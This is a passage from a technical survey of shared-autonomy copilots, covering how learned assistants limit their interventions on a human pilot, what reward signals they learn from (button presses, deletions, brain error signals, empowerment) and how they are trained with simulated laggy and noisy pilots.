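Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes one quantity, while this problem has an objective and a constraint. Schaff and Walter combine them using a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which works like a price for falling below the floor:

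$$\min_{\pi_r} \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\|a_r\|\big] + \lambda\,\big(d - J(\pi_r)\big)\Big\}$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. The policy update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. It weights keeping corrections small by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and raising the return by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the two count equally when λ is 1, and the return gets 90% of the weight when λ is 9. The λ update raises λ when the return is below the floor and lowers λ when the return is above it.

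Suppose the floor on the return is 100 and the team averages 60. λ rises, so the next policy updates put more weight on the return and the copilot corrects the pilot more. If the average climbs past 100, λ falls and the corrections shrink. Training should settle close to the floor. If the pilot's unaided return is already above the floor, the best correction is zero and the copilot should learn to do nothing.

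The floor applies to an average across attempts and across the simulated pilots used in training. A copilot can therefore meet the floor even if some attempts end in a crash, or if it works much better for one kind of pilot than another.

### Why the copilot doesn't just cancel the pilot

A copilot that only had to avoid crashes could set $a_r = -a_h$ and cancel every command. Schaff and Walter give the example of a car that avoids collisions by staying still. The penalty on corrections discourages this, because cancelling a command takes a correction of the same size. If the commands have an average size of 0.8, cancelling them all incurs an average penalty of 0.8 per step, while a correction of 0.5 in 8% of steps incurs an average of only 0.04. If these occasional corrections are enough to reach the floor, training will favor them.

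The penalty discourages cancelling but does not rule it out. The reward in Schaff and Walter's experiments does not depend on reaching the pilot's goal, so a drone that hovers safely until time runs out can still earn a good return. One of their copilots, trained with a lagging pilot, did something close to this in a simulated task where the pilot flies a drone to a floating target. It cut this pilot's crash rate from 23.4% to 0.8%, but also cut the success rate from 67.6% to 6.0%.

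A copilot trained with a noisy pilot, which acts at random half the time, did much better with that pilot, raising the success rate from 77.2% to 91.7% and cutting the crash rate from 21.2% to 0.2%. Both copilots had the same objective, so the penalty alone doesn't determine whether the pilot keeps useful control. Human pilots flew the drone with a third copilot, trained with imitations of real people. Schaff and Walter note that it often overrode their commands in order to stabilize the drone, which caused more attempts to run out of time.

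Sha and colleagues keep corrections small in a simpler way. Their robot arm executes $a_h \oplus k\,a_r$, where ⊕ adds movements and combines rotations, and $k$ (α in their paper) is a fixed scale that converts the copilot's output into a physical distance or angle. They don't use a floor or a multiplier, although the reward includes a term that discourages large actions. A small $k$ makes it hard for the copilot to undo a large movement by the operator, but also limits how big a mistake the copilot can correct.

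This worked well for assembly tasks that need millimeter precision. When operators picked up a peg, the copilot held the gripper centered above it while they decided when to grasp. When they threaded a nut, it kept the gripper aligned and amplified their turns. Such corrections rarely need to conflict with the operator's intentions, since the operator also wants the gripper aligned.

### Choosing the closest safe action

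Executing the closest acceptable action can also work with continuous controls. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies this idea to AI-assisted motorsport. At each moment, the software solves an optimization problem to find the action that differs least from the driver's while meeting a safety condition. This condition, a *control barrier function*, tests whether an action will keep the vehicle within a set of states from which it can stay safe. The software learns the test from experience and doesn't need a model of the dynamics.

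Under this rule, any safe action is acceptable, even if it is far from the best. A driver who takes a slow line through a corner keeps control, whereas a copilot using the tolerance rule might intervene because a faster line has a higher value. The safety guarantee holds only if the learned test is accurate. *Safety with Agency* reports a very high rate of safe driving in experiments, which supports the method but does not guarantee safety.

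Systems that blend the human's command with the software's also need to check that the result is safe. If the human steers left around an obstacle and the software steers right, the average of the two commands leads straight into it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore imposes safety as a hard constraint after blending, when the software converts a robot's desired hand movement into joint movements.

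Designers can also measure how closely two continuous commands agree before combining them. Jain and Argall's method, as described in *SAPS*, uses the cosine of the angle between the human's command and the machine's as evidence about what the person intends. The cosine is 1 when the commands point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

### Limiting how often the copilot intervenes

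Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, object that α is hard to interpret because a user who sets it to 0.6 can't tell how often the copilot will take over. Designers also have to write a new similarity measure for each task. Schaff and Walter's method avoids both problems but requires a minimum return, which is hard to choose without knowing the task and the pilot well.

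Tan and colleagues' copilots maximize the return while limiting the number of interventions, meaning steps at which the executed action differs from the pilot's. This definition treats small and large changes the same, which makes sense for separate key presses. For continuous controls, the definition as written would count even a tiny change in thrust as a full intervention.

The strictest of their methods gives the copilot a budget $b$ of interventions for each attempt. Each intervention uses one unit, and when the budget reaches zero, the machine executes whatever the pilot sends. The extended state becomes $[s, a^h, b]$, so the copilot can learn to save its interventions for when they matter most. It also loses reward each time it tries to intervene with no budget left. At Lunar Lander's 50 steps a second, a budget of 50 gives the copilot one second of control in an attempt that can last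 20 seconds.

Another method has no cap but subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for every intervention, so the copilot intervenes only when it expects to gain more than λ. In the four-action example, replacing the pilot's action with the best one gains 10 − 4 = 6 points, so a copilot with a penalty of 5 would intervene and one with a penalty of 7 would not. Adding an action worth −100 changes neither decision. However, the penalty doesn't depend on how far the new action is from the pilot's, so a copilot that intervenes has no reason to stay close. It would pick the action worth 10 and reverse the pilot's steering, whereas the tolerance rule at α = 0.2 kept the steering.

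A suitable λ depends on the scale of the reward, so a third method adjusts it automatically. The user chooses a target rate $c'$, the share of steps in which the copilot may intervene. After each step, the software updates the penalty:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,(c' - I)$$

where $I$ is 1 if the copilot intervened and 0 if not, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10%, each intervention raises λ by 0.9η and each step without one lowers it by 0.1η. These changes balance when the copilot intervenes in one step out of ten.

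Tan and colleagues tested the methods on Lunar Lander with four simulated pilots and on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with one. For each setting, they trained ten copilots and ran each for 100 attempts. The fixed penalty generally gave the best return for a given rate of intervention and clearly beat the tolerance rule in almost every case. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the best possible return while intervening in 21% of steps. The budget did about as well as the tolerance rule with three of the Lunar Lander pilots but did very badly with the lagging pilot, whose attempts last longer and use up the budget too early.

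The automatic method had a high intervention rate whatever the target. Tan and colleagues say that setting the target to 0.1 amounts to telling the copilot "I do not want to lose control more than 10% of the time", but they acknowledge that the method can't serve a user who wants very few interventions. In theory, λ should keep rising until the rate falls to the target. The rate may stay too high because they make only one small adjustment per step and do not solve the constrained problem exactly.

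Copilots intervened more when the lander was falling fast or tilting steeply, which suggests that they were responding to danger. In a comparison using the sensor pilot, the tolerance rule also made the copilot intervene above the landing site, where the pilot was rightly doing nothing. The landing site never moved in this comparison, so the copilot didn't need the pilot's private information.

All of these results come from simulated pilots, which have no preferences about being overridden. Tan and colleagues treat the number of interventions as a reasonable stand-in for a person's experience, but they did not test whether people prefer copilots that intervene less. A person might accept many small adjustments more readily than one override at a critical moment.

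### Asking for help when the machine is unsure

A learned action value doesn't indicate how reliable it is, so a copilot using the tolerance rule can override the pilot just as readily in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones. The blending systems that Dragan and Srinivasa studied took into account confidence about the user's goal. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a driving system that measures the machine's uncertainty about its own plan.

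The system has an existing autonomous planner, which proposes several possible paths for each camera frame. The uncertainty score combines how much the paths in one frame differ from each other with how much the average path changes between frames:

$$u_t = \frac{w_1\,\text{IntraVar}_t + w_2\,\text{InterVar}_t}{w_1 + w_2}$$

The first term is high when the planner is undecided at a given moment, and the second is high when the planner keeps changing its plan. If $u_t$ exceeds a threshold, the system asks the driver for input. The driver can also intervene at any time.

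The score doesn't detect a mistake that every proposed path shares and that stays the same from frame to frame. In that case, the score stays low and the system doesn't request help.

Once the driver acts, the system turns the driver's plan and the planner's plan into short descriptions, such as "stop", "turn left" or "slow down". A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, receives these along with three recent camera frames, the state of the car and a description of the driver's attention. It can choose either plan or propose one that combines them. For example, if a driver swerves over a solid yellow line to avoid an open car door while another car approaches, the model can combine the driver's wish to pass with the planner's caution, which averaging the two steering paths would not do. Unlike the other copilots in this section, this one doesn't learn its control-sharing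 rule by reinforcement learning.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the choice between plans using a simulated driver whose plan was correct 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The system chose the driver's plan whenever that plan was correct. Its accuracy was 100%, 93.3% and 90% in the three conditions, whereas always following the driver would have given 75%, 50% and 25%. With the least reliable driver, one in five of the driver's plans the system accepted was wrong.

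In a survey, 38 people looked at 40 driving scenarios and agreed with the system's choice in 92% of cases. They judged still images and text descriptions, so the survey doesn't show how they would have felt if the system had overruled them while they were driving.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the help requests separately in 180 simulated scenarios. Compared with the planner alone, adding human input reduced the collision rate from 46.1% to 38.9% and raised route completion from 65.5% to 74.2%. Some improvement is to be expected, since the human gave the system extra information. The comparison doesn't show whether the language model's choices were better than always following the driver when the planner is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues leave extensive testing with people in live control to future work.

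### How the rules differ

The table compares what each rule works with, what designers must supply besides a reward or an existing planner, and whether the pilot or the copilot prevails when they disagree.

| Rule | Type of action | What designers must supply | Who wins a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance rule (Reddy and colleagues) | A short list of discrete actions | A similarity measure and α | The pilot, if the action is good enough; otherwise the copilot, which stays as close to it as it can |
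| Constrained residual (Schaff and Walter) | Continuous | A floor on the return | The copilot, when a correction is needed to keep the average return above the floor |
| Fixed-scale residual (Sha and colleagues) | Continuous | A scale for corrections | The pilot on large movements, the copilot on fine adjustments |
| Closest safe action (*Safety with Agency*) | Continuous | A definition of safety | The copilot on safety, the pilot on everything else |
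| Intervention budget (Tan and colleagues) | Mainly discrete | A number of interventions | The copilot until the budget runs out, then the pilot |
| Intervention penalty (Tan and colleagues) | Mainly discrete | A penalty or a target rate | The copilot, if it expects to gain more than the penalty |
| Choice between plans (Nguyen and colleagues) | Whole driving plans | An uncertainty threshold and a vision-language model | Whichever plan the model selects, or a combination |

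The difference matters most when the pilot is right and the copilot lacks the information to know it. Suppose a lander could be heading for site A or site B, and reaching the right one is worth 10 points. The pilot wants B and steers towards it. The copilot has seen many pilots land at A, so even after this input its values imply a 70% chance that A is the goal. It therefore values steering towards A at 7 points, steering towards B at 3, and the worst available action at 0.

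At α = 0.2, the cutoff is 5.6, so the copilot steers towards A and overrules a pilot who has made no mistake. At α = 0.6, the cutoff is 2.8 and the copilot accepts the pilot's action. An intervention penalty prevents the override only if it is more than 4 points. A copilot that considers only safety has no reason to intervene if both routes are equally safe, but it also can't help a pilot who is steering safely towards the wrong site.

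## What is the agent rewarded for when it does not know the goal?

A copilot learns its values, including a mistaken preference for site A, from the rewards in training. No pilot wants to crash, so designers can write a penalty for crashing in advance, but they can't do the same for reaching the right site because only the pilot knows which site that is.

Reddy and colleagues therefore split the reward into two parts:

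$$R(s, a, s') = R_{\text{general}}(s, a, s') + R_{\text{feedback}}(s, a, s')$$

The designers write the formula for $R_{\text{general}}$, and the software computes it at every step. In Lunar Lander, it penalizes speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the pilot wants to land. $R_{\text{feedback}}$ depends on the pilot's private information. The designers don't know its formula, and the copilot only receives its value, typically once per attempt. In Lunar Lander, it is a large positive number for landing at the intended site and a large negative one for crashing or leaving the screen. The division isn't strict, since the penalty for crashing is part of $R_{\text{feedback}}$ even though it is the same for every pilot.

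### Learning from a reward that depends on a hidden goal

Nobody tells the copilot the goal, even during training. It learns the average reward for each action in each extended state, which for the feedback term is

$$\bar{R}(\tilde{s}, a) = \sum_g P(g \mid \tilde{s})\, R_g(s, a)$$

where $R_g$ is the feedback when the goal is $g$. The copilot never calculates this sum, but averaging over many attempts gives the same result.

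In the example with two landing pads, suppose the pilot presses a button worth one point after each landing on the intended pad. Following the signal then earns 0.76 points on average, and going against it earns 0.19. Trying each choice about ten times would usually be enough to show which is better.

Without the pilot's input, the feedback is averaged over every possible goal, so the copilot can learn only what helps pilots in general. For example, the copilot that Reddy and colleagues trained without pilot input succeeded in only 2% of attempts with the sensor pilot.

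Random mistakes in the feedback slow learning but don't change which choice looks better, unless they are very common. If the pilot reports a fraction $m$ of successes as failures and a fraction $f$ of failures as successes, the gap between the two choices is multiplied by $1 - m - f$. With 10% errors of each kind, the averages become 0.71 and 0.25. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more harmful. If a pilot presses the button after every smooth landing, on either pad, the copilot learns to land smoothly but doesn't learn which pad to land on.

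### Feedback from corrections

*X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) spares users the extra work of pressing a button after every attempt by using the fact that people already delete their mistakes when they type. Its interface is for people who can't use a keyboard and select words in another way, such as by looking at them. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each word the user keeps and 0 for each word the user deletes.

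A neural network learns to predict the probability that the user will keep word $a$ after giving input $u$. The software multiplies this by the probability that an existing interface, $\bar{\pi}$, gives to the word:

$$\pi(a \mid u) \propto p(r = 1 \mid u, a)\; \bar{\pi}(a \mid u)$$

Suppose the existing interface gives "cat" a probability of 50%, "car" 30% and "can" 20%. From past deletions, the network estimates that this user would keep these words with probabilities of 20%, 90% and 10%. Multiplying each word's two probabilities gives 10%, 27% and 2%. After rescaling so that the three add up to 100%, "car" has a probability of 69%.

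In the main study, 12 people chose among eight words on a screen while a webcam recorded their eyes. The existing interface was a gaze tracker calibrated once at the start of each condition. It couldn't adjust when someone moved their head or the light changed. X2T was more accurate than the existing interface for 10 of the 12 people over 250 selections, and its advantage grew with use. It helped less when the gaze tracker already worked well.

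X2T depends on users deleting wrong words and keeping right ones. The reward is a false 0 if a user changes their mind and deletes a correct word, or a false 1 if they leave an error in place. Typing is unusually convenient because a backspace refers to one word and repairs the mistake. A drone pilot can't undo a crash, and a failed flight doesn't show which of several hundred actions caused the failure.

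*ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) kept the single button press per attempt but extracted more information from it. Twelve people used their gaze to control a simulated robot arm with seven joints, flipping light switches, opening a shelf door to reach objects and turning a valve. The arm had already practiced tasks of this kind without a user, using ordinary rewards for known goals, so it only had to learn what each person's gaze meant.

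When a user reports success, the software takes the final state, such as the position of the switch that moved, as the goal of that attempt. The practiced policy then supplies the best action for that goal at each step, and the interface learns to imitate those actions instead of the ones it took. On the assumption that people retry a task until it works, the software also gives the same goal to the failed attempts before the success and learns from them in the same way.

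In under 10 minutes of use, the interface learned to turn 128 gaze measurements into joint movements. Most participants succeeded more often with it than with an interface that didn't adapt. Participants used their eyes in different ways, and some looked at distant parts of the screen to indicate different targets.

Relabeling fails if the user gives up on one switch and flips another, because every failed attempt in the series is then labeled with the wrong goal. It also requires a goal that the software can infer from the final state. The software can do this for a switch, whose final position is obvious, but it can't tell from the end of a flight what made a drone pilot's footage of injured animals good.

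### Brain signals that mark an error

When a person notices a mistake, their brain produces an electrical pattern called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that these signals are attractive as a reward because they are involuntary, so people can give feedback without interrupting what they are doing. However, many earlier systems needed calibration for each user or had to adjust their decoders during use.

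Guenther and Rus, with colleagues at MIT, had already used error signals to control a Baxter robot in real time as it chose between two objects. A second error signal, which arose during the interaction, greatly improved decoding.

Oklahoma State University's *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026) describes a system for remote work in dangerous places, such as nuclear sites being dismantled. When the operator's cap detects an error signal, the robot can slow down, stop or return control to the operator. The system also includes formal rules about what the robot may do, which Expansión reports are meant to keep a misread brain signal from causing a more dangerous reaction. The university gives no results. The signal immediately changes who is in control, rather than rewarding a copilot during training.

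*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses the signals for reinforcement learning. A simulated arm has to carry an object past obstacles, and the experiment repeats the training with 12 decoders, each based on recordings from a different person who was watching a robot rather than steering it.

This difference could matter in shared autonomy. A pilot who notices pressing the wrong key may also produce an error signal, which would penalize the copilot for the pilot's mistake. A helpful override might also surprise the pilot and look like a mistake. A copilot trained to avoid error signals could therefore learn to do what the pilot expects, even when another action would be better.

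Decoding is also unreliable. *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* reports an average AUC of 0.77 for a decoder that worked across people, who controlled a robotic exoskeleton by imagining movements. Given one moment with an error and one without, the decoder gives the moment with the error a higher error score 77% of the time. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a decoder with equal rates of misses and false alarms would have about 30% of each. In the two-pad example, these error rates would shrink the gap between the choices from 0.57 to 0.23, and the copilot would need about nine times as many attempts to tell them apart.

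### Leaving the goal out of the reward

Designers can also drop the feedback term and reward only what every pilot wants, as Schaff and Walter did with their constrained residual copilot, so the pilot doesn't have to judge anything. The same copilot can help both a pilot who wants to land and one who wants to fly to a floating target, as long as the machine and its dangers are the same.

The drawback is that the copilot earns nothing for helping the pilot reach a particular goal, so if reaching the goal involves any risk, the copilot does better by staying away. Schaff and Walter's penalty on corrections only partly solved this, as the lagging pilot's low success rate showed.

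A general reward can also implicitly assume something about the goal. The perching task, for example, penalizes distance from the landing pad, which would work against a pilot who wanted to hover by the door and film.

### Rewarding the pilot's influence

*Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions affect what happens later. A copilot that maximizes it tries to keep the person's options open without knowing which one they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", define the empowerment of a state $s$ as

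$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of the person's actions, $S_T$ is the state $T$ steps later, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions. $I$ is the *mutual information* between the actions and the later state:

$$I(A; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the later state, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the person's actions are known.

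Suppose a pilot has four keys and each reliably takes the lander to a different place. Empowerment is then $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the four keys lead to only two places, it falls to 1 bit. If the copilot ignores the keys, empowerment is zero, however far the lander travels. Random gusts of wind don't raise empowerment, because they add uncertainty that knowing the pilot's actions doesn't remove.

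Du and colleagues add this quantity to an ordinary reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s)$$

where $c$ sets its weight. They first tested the idea in a simulated grid where blocks trapped a person and an assistant could move the blocks. This isn't shared autonomy in the strict sense, since the two don't operate the same controls, but it allows a direct comparison with goal inference.

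When blocks surrounded the person on all four sides, goal inference succeeded in every trial if the assistant had a list of two possible goals that included the real one. Success fell to 55% if that list omitted the real goal, and to 50% if the list contained every square. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside it, giving no further evidence about where they wanted to go. An assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded in all 100 trials, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 with goal inference and the correct short list.

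Calculating empowerment was too slow for live control of Lunar Lander, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. The software simulates ten random flights from the current state and measures how widely their final positions vary. Unlike true empowerment, this measure rises when wind scatters those positions. It also appears to measure where the lander could go regardless of whether the pilot's commands affect it.

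Twenty people then played the game with two copilots, one of which received this bonus. The average success rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it. Participants said the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also felt more in control with it on average, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of survey questions.

Both copilots were also rewarded for landing at the right site, although neither could see where it was. So the study shows that empowerment can be useful alongside feedback about the goal, but doesn't test whether it can replace that feedback. In simulation, the empowerment bonus raised the noisy pilot's success rate from 8.5% to 30.7%, but barely changed the lagging pilot's, which was 38.4% without it and 37.3% with it.

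The best weight in simulation was small, at $c = 0.001$. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Landing lowers empowerment, even when the pilot wants to land, because a lander on the ground can no longer reach the many places it could reach from the air.

### Measuring influence from what people actually do

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version called *effective empowerment*, which is based on how the person actually behaves and leaves out the maximum over possible behavior:

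$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

$\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the assistant, and $s^+$ is a state at a random later time. Because of the sum over time, the assistant has a reason to act now in ways that give the person more influence later.

To estimate this, the software learns two scores for how likely a later state is, one that takes the person's latest action into account and one that doesn't. The assistant's reward is the first score minus the second. If the action doesn't help predict the later state, it had no influence and the reward averages zero. This method doesn't need the random simulated flights, which give poor estimates in complicated environments.

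Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and how well the person does:

$$\mathcal{J} \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

$\mathcal{J}$ is the person's expected return averaged over possible goals, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\beta$ describes how consistently the person chooses better actions. If $\beta$ stays the same, quadrupling empowerment doubles the guaranteed minimum.

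The proof assumes that the person chooses better actions exponentially more often, that every state can eventually be reached, and that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 for the distant future to count. It also assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly, so that no state is more likely than another to be valuable. This assumption doesn't fit Lunar Lander, where players want to be on the ground between two flags. The result is also only a lower bound on the average. An assistant can raise this bound while making things worse for someone with a particular goal, or even while lowering the average itself.

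The main test used *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a program that imitates human players. The table shows the average reward with four kinds of assistant.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

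Effective empowerment did best in every layout. Reward inference, which estimates what the person wants, was barely better than random actions in the first layout, about as good in the second and much worse in the third. Because reward inference did so poorly, these results are weak evidence of how empowerment compares with goal inference that works. Myers and colleagues did not test their method with real people.

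They also warn that empowerment can conflict with goals that close off other options. Their example is a couple who can't travel as freely after having a child. An assistant shouldn't discourage them from having a child for that reason.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

Maximizing the pilot's influence can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to a grid world like the one in AvE. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower with a trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

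Across 400 random layouts, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of cases, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96%. Even a tiny drop in the bystander's empowerment counts, so rates near 50% could partly reflect chance, and the difference between the two assistants is more informative. That difference was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, with rates of 96% for the goal-inferring assistant and 27% for the empowerment assistant.

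Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it predicted the future, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. Some of the harm came from doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant did not move the box because freeing the bystander never helped the user.

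Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective reduced the problem. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

### What each reward asks of the user

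| Source of reward | What the user does besides steering | What it can teach the copilot by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Button press (Reddy and colleagues) | Judges each attempt | Whatever the user tends to approve, such as smooth landings in the wrong place |
| Button press with relabeling (Chen and colleagues) | Judges each attempt and retries the same task until it works | The wrong meaning for an input, if the user switches tasks |
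| Backspaces (Gao and colleagues) | Deletes errors as usual | To avoid correct words that the user deleted after a change of mind |
| Error-related brain signals | Wears an electrode cap, often after calibration | To avoid surprising the user, even when a surprise would help |
| General conditions only | Nothing | To stay safe and never reach the goal |
| Empowerment | Nothing | To keep options open when the user wants to commit to one |

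These rewards differ greatly for a copilot that hovers safely above the correct pad until time runs out. A button press at the end signals failure. A reward for general conditions may be as high as it would be for a perfect landing, and an empowerment reward may be even higher than for a perfect landing. Error signals are hard to predict because a copilot that waits too long may never make a single identifiable mistake for the pilot to react to.

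The choice of reward also affects how much the pilot has to do after training. A copilot can learn from feedback about the goal to do some of the work of reaching it, as the perching copilot does when the pilot releases the keys. With a reward that ignores the goal, the copilot can make the machine easier to steer, but the pilot still has to bring it to the right place.

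## How can the agent be trained without exhausting the human?

A copilot needs to train with a source of pilot input to learn what that input means, but people tire long before a reinforcement learning algorithm has enough data. In the Lunar Lander study by Reddy and colleagues, each participant played 30 attempts with the copilot, which took at most ten minutes, while training with simulated pilots took up to 800 attempts. Schaff and Walter trained their copilot for 100 million steps, which at 50 steps a second would take a person 23 days of nonstop play.

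Much of this experience goes into learning to control the machine. A new copilot can neither fly nor interpret the pilot, so nearly every attempt fails, and a report of failure doesn't show which skill was at fault. Chen and colleagues tested an interface that had to learn both skills at once from a simulated user's feedback. Its success rate was zero at flipping switches and at reaching for bottles. Their full method, which practices the tasks first, reached 83% on the switches and 79% on the bottles.

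### Learning more from each attempt

Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, so it can learn from actions the copilot would not have chosen. This suits shared autonomy, because the copilot often executes the pilot's action instead of the one with the highest value. An off-policy copilot can also store every step of every attempt and learn from it repeatedly, whereas *on-policy* methods such as PPO need fresh data from the current policy and soon discard it.

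Each stored step contains the extended state $\tilde{s}$, the executed action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next extended state $\tilde{s}'$, which includes the pilot's next input. Reddy and colleagues train the network to move $Q(\tilde{s}, a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat{Q}\big(\tilde{s}',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(\tilde{s}', a')\big)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is an older copy of the network that the software refreshes from time to time. The current network picks the next action and the older copy scores it. If one network did both, it would tend to pick actions whose values it had overestimated, and those errors would feed into later targets.

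The standard deep Q-learning algorithm updates the network after every step. At 50 steps a second, the steps are only 20 milliseconds apart, and Reddy and colleagues point out that updating this often can make the controls lag. They used a variant, neural fitted Q-iteration, which waits until the attempt ends and then makes a batch of updates. This keeps the controls responsive, but the copilot can't correct a recurring mistake partway through an attempt.

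Storing old data also has a drawback when the person is still learning. The copilot may keep learning from the person's first few attempts at steering as a beginner, even after their technique has changed.

### Practicing before the pilot arrives

A copilot can learn to do things that every pilot wants, such as staying upright, without a pilot present. In both of their studies with people, Reddy and colleagues pretrained the copilot this way, then fine-tuned it on data from the human pilots. For the perching task, they used a simple simulator that modeled the drone as a point that followed velocity commands perfectly. Each simulated flight had a random camera angle that the copilot couldn't observe, so pretraining could teach it to fly to the pad but not where to point the camera.

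In this task, the copilot probably had little left to learn from fine-tuning. The drone executed every key press, so the pilot could aim the camera directly, and the copilot only had to avoid turning it away again.

Chen and colleagues' gaze-controlled arm still has to learn what each person's gaze means. After 20 attempts, the pretrained arm began to outperform a non-adaptive interface. Much of this efficiency came from relabeling failed attempts with the goal of the next successful one. In simulation, the success rate on the switches dropped from 83% to 54% without relabeling, close to the non-adaptive interface's 50%. The method requires designers to choose a range of practice tasks and write a reward for each, so it's less useful when they can't anticipate what people will want to do.

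### Starting from recordings

Recordings of people using an existing interface can replace part of the live training. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a system called ORBIT. The paper's first author recorded 1,200 attempts (roughly six hours) at steering through simulated rooms by looking left, right, up or down. Twelve other people then used ORBIT for 200 attempts each while it continued to learn.

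*Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings. In ORBIT, one network processes a whole recorded attempt, including whether it succeeded, and summarizes what the user seems to have wanted. The software uses this summary to estimate the value $Q$ of each recorded action and the value $V$ of the user's situation. During live use, the attempt isn't finished yet, so another network learns to infer the user's intent from the inputs so far. The interface then learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by $e^{\beta(Q - V)}$, where $\beta$ is a constant, so that actions that were better than usual for the situation count for more. During live use, each update draws half its data from the recordings so that the interface doesn't forget what it learned from them.

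After 100 attempts, or 30 minutes, the participants did better on average with ORBIT than with the original interface. The person who had made the recordings needed fewer than 20 attempts and eventually succeeded every time. Participants whose gaze signals were closer to the recorded ones benefited more, and some who were already good with the original interface did slightly worse.

In tests with a simulated user, ORBIT succeeded in 95.2% of attempts after learning from 1,000 recordings and 69.3% after learning from 100. Without recordings, it reached only 17.9% after 500 live attempts, compared with 79.9% for the original interface. Imitating only the successful recordings, without reinforcement learning, gave 90.0%, so imitation alone accounts for about two-thirds of ORBIT's improvement over the original interface.

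*Incremental learning* continues this process throughout a system's use. The system in *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024) updates its assistance after each interaction. In a cereal-pouring example, it had learned to avoid a collision by the fourth trial. It still needed pretraining to be useful the first time. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes this pretraining as training on simulated movements.

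### Laggy, noisy and sensor pilots

A program can stand in for the person for as long as training requires. Reddy and colleagues made two such pilots by training an agent that knew the landing site and then making it fly worse. The *laggy pilot* (called the lagging pilot in the earlier comparisons) imitates slow reactions. It has an 85% chance of repeating its previous action, so it keeps each action for almost seven steps on average, or 0.13 seconds. The *noisy pilot* imitates pressing the wrong key. It is ε-greedy with ε = 0.3, meaning it takes a random action in 30% of steps and its best action otherwise. Their *sensor pilot* only signals the direction of the landing site.

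They trained a copilot with each of these pilots and one with no pilot, then tested every combination over 100 attempts. The table shows how often each pair landed successfully.

| Training pilot | Tested with no pilot | Tested with sensor pilot | Tested with laggy pilot | Tested with noisy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Sensor | 18% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Laggy | 0% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
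| Noisy | 10% | 10% | 38% | 21% |

The copilot trained with no pilot helped the laggy pilot about as well as the one trained with that pilot, so Reddy and colleagues suggested that pretraining without a person could save the person's time. Each pair made 100 attempts, so even the difference between 29% and 38% could be due to chance, and the results don't show which training partner is best for the laggy pilot.

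A copilot trained without a pilot can be worse than no copilot until it has trained with one. The noisy pilot succeeded in only 4% of attempts with the copilot that had trained this way, but in 21% to 23% with the other three. In a separate test, it landed 15% of the time with no copilot.

Some methods need no pilot during training. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) trains its copilot without one and uses laggy and noisy pilots only to test it.

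### Pilots copied from people

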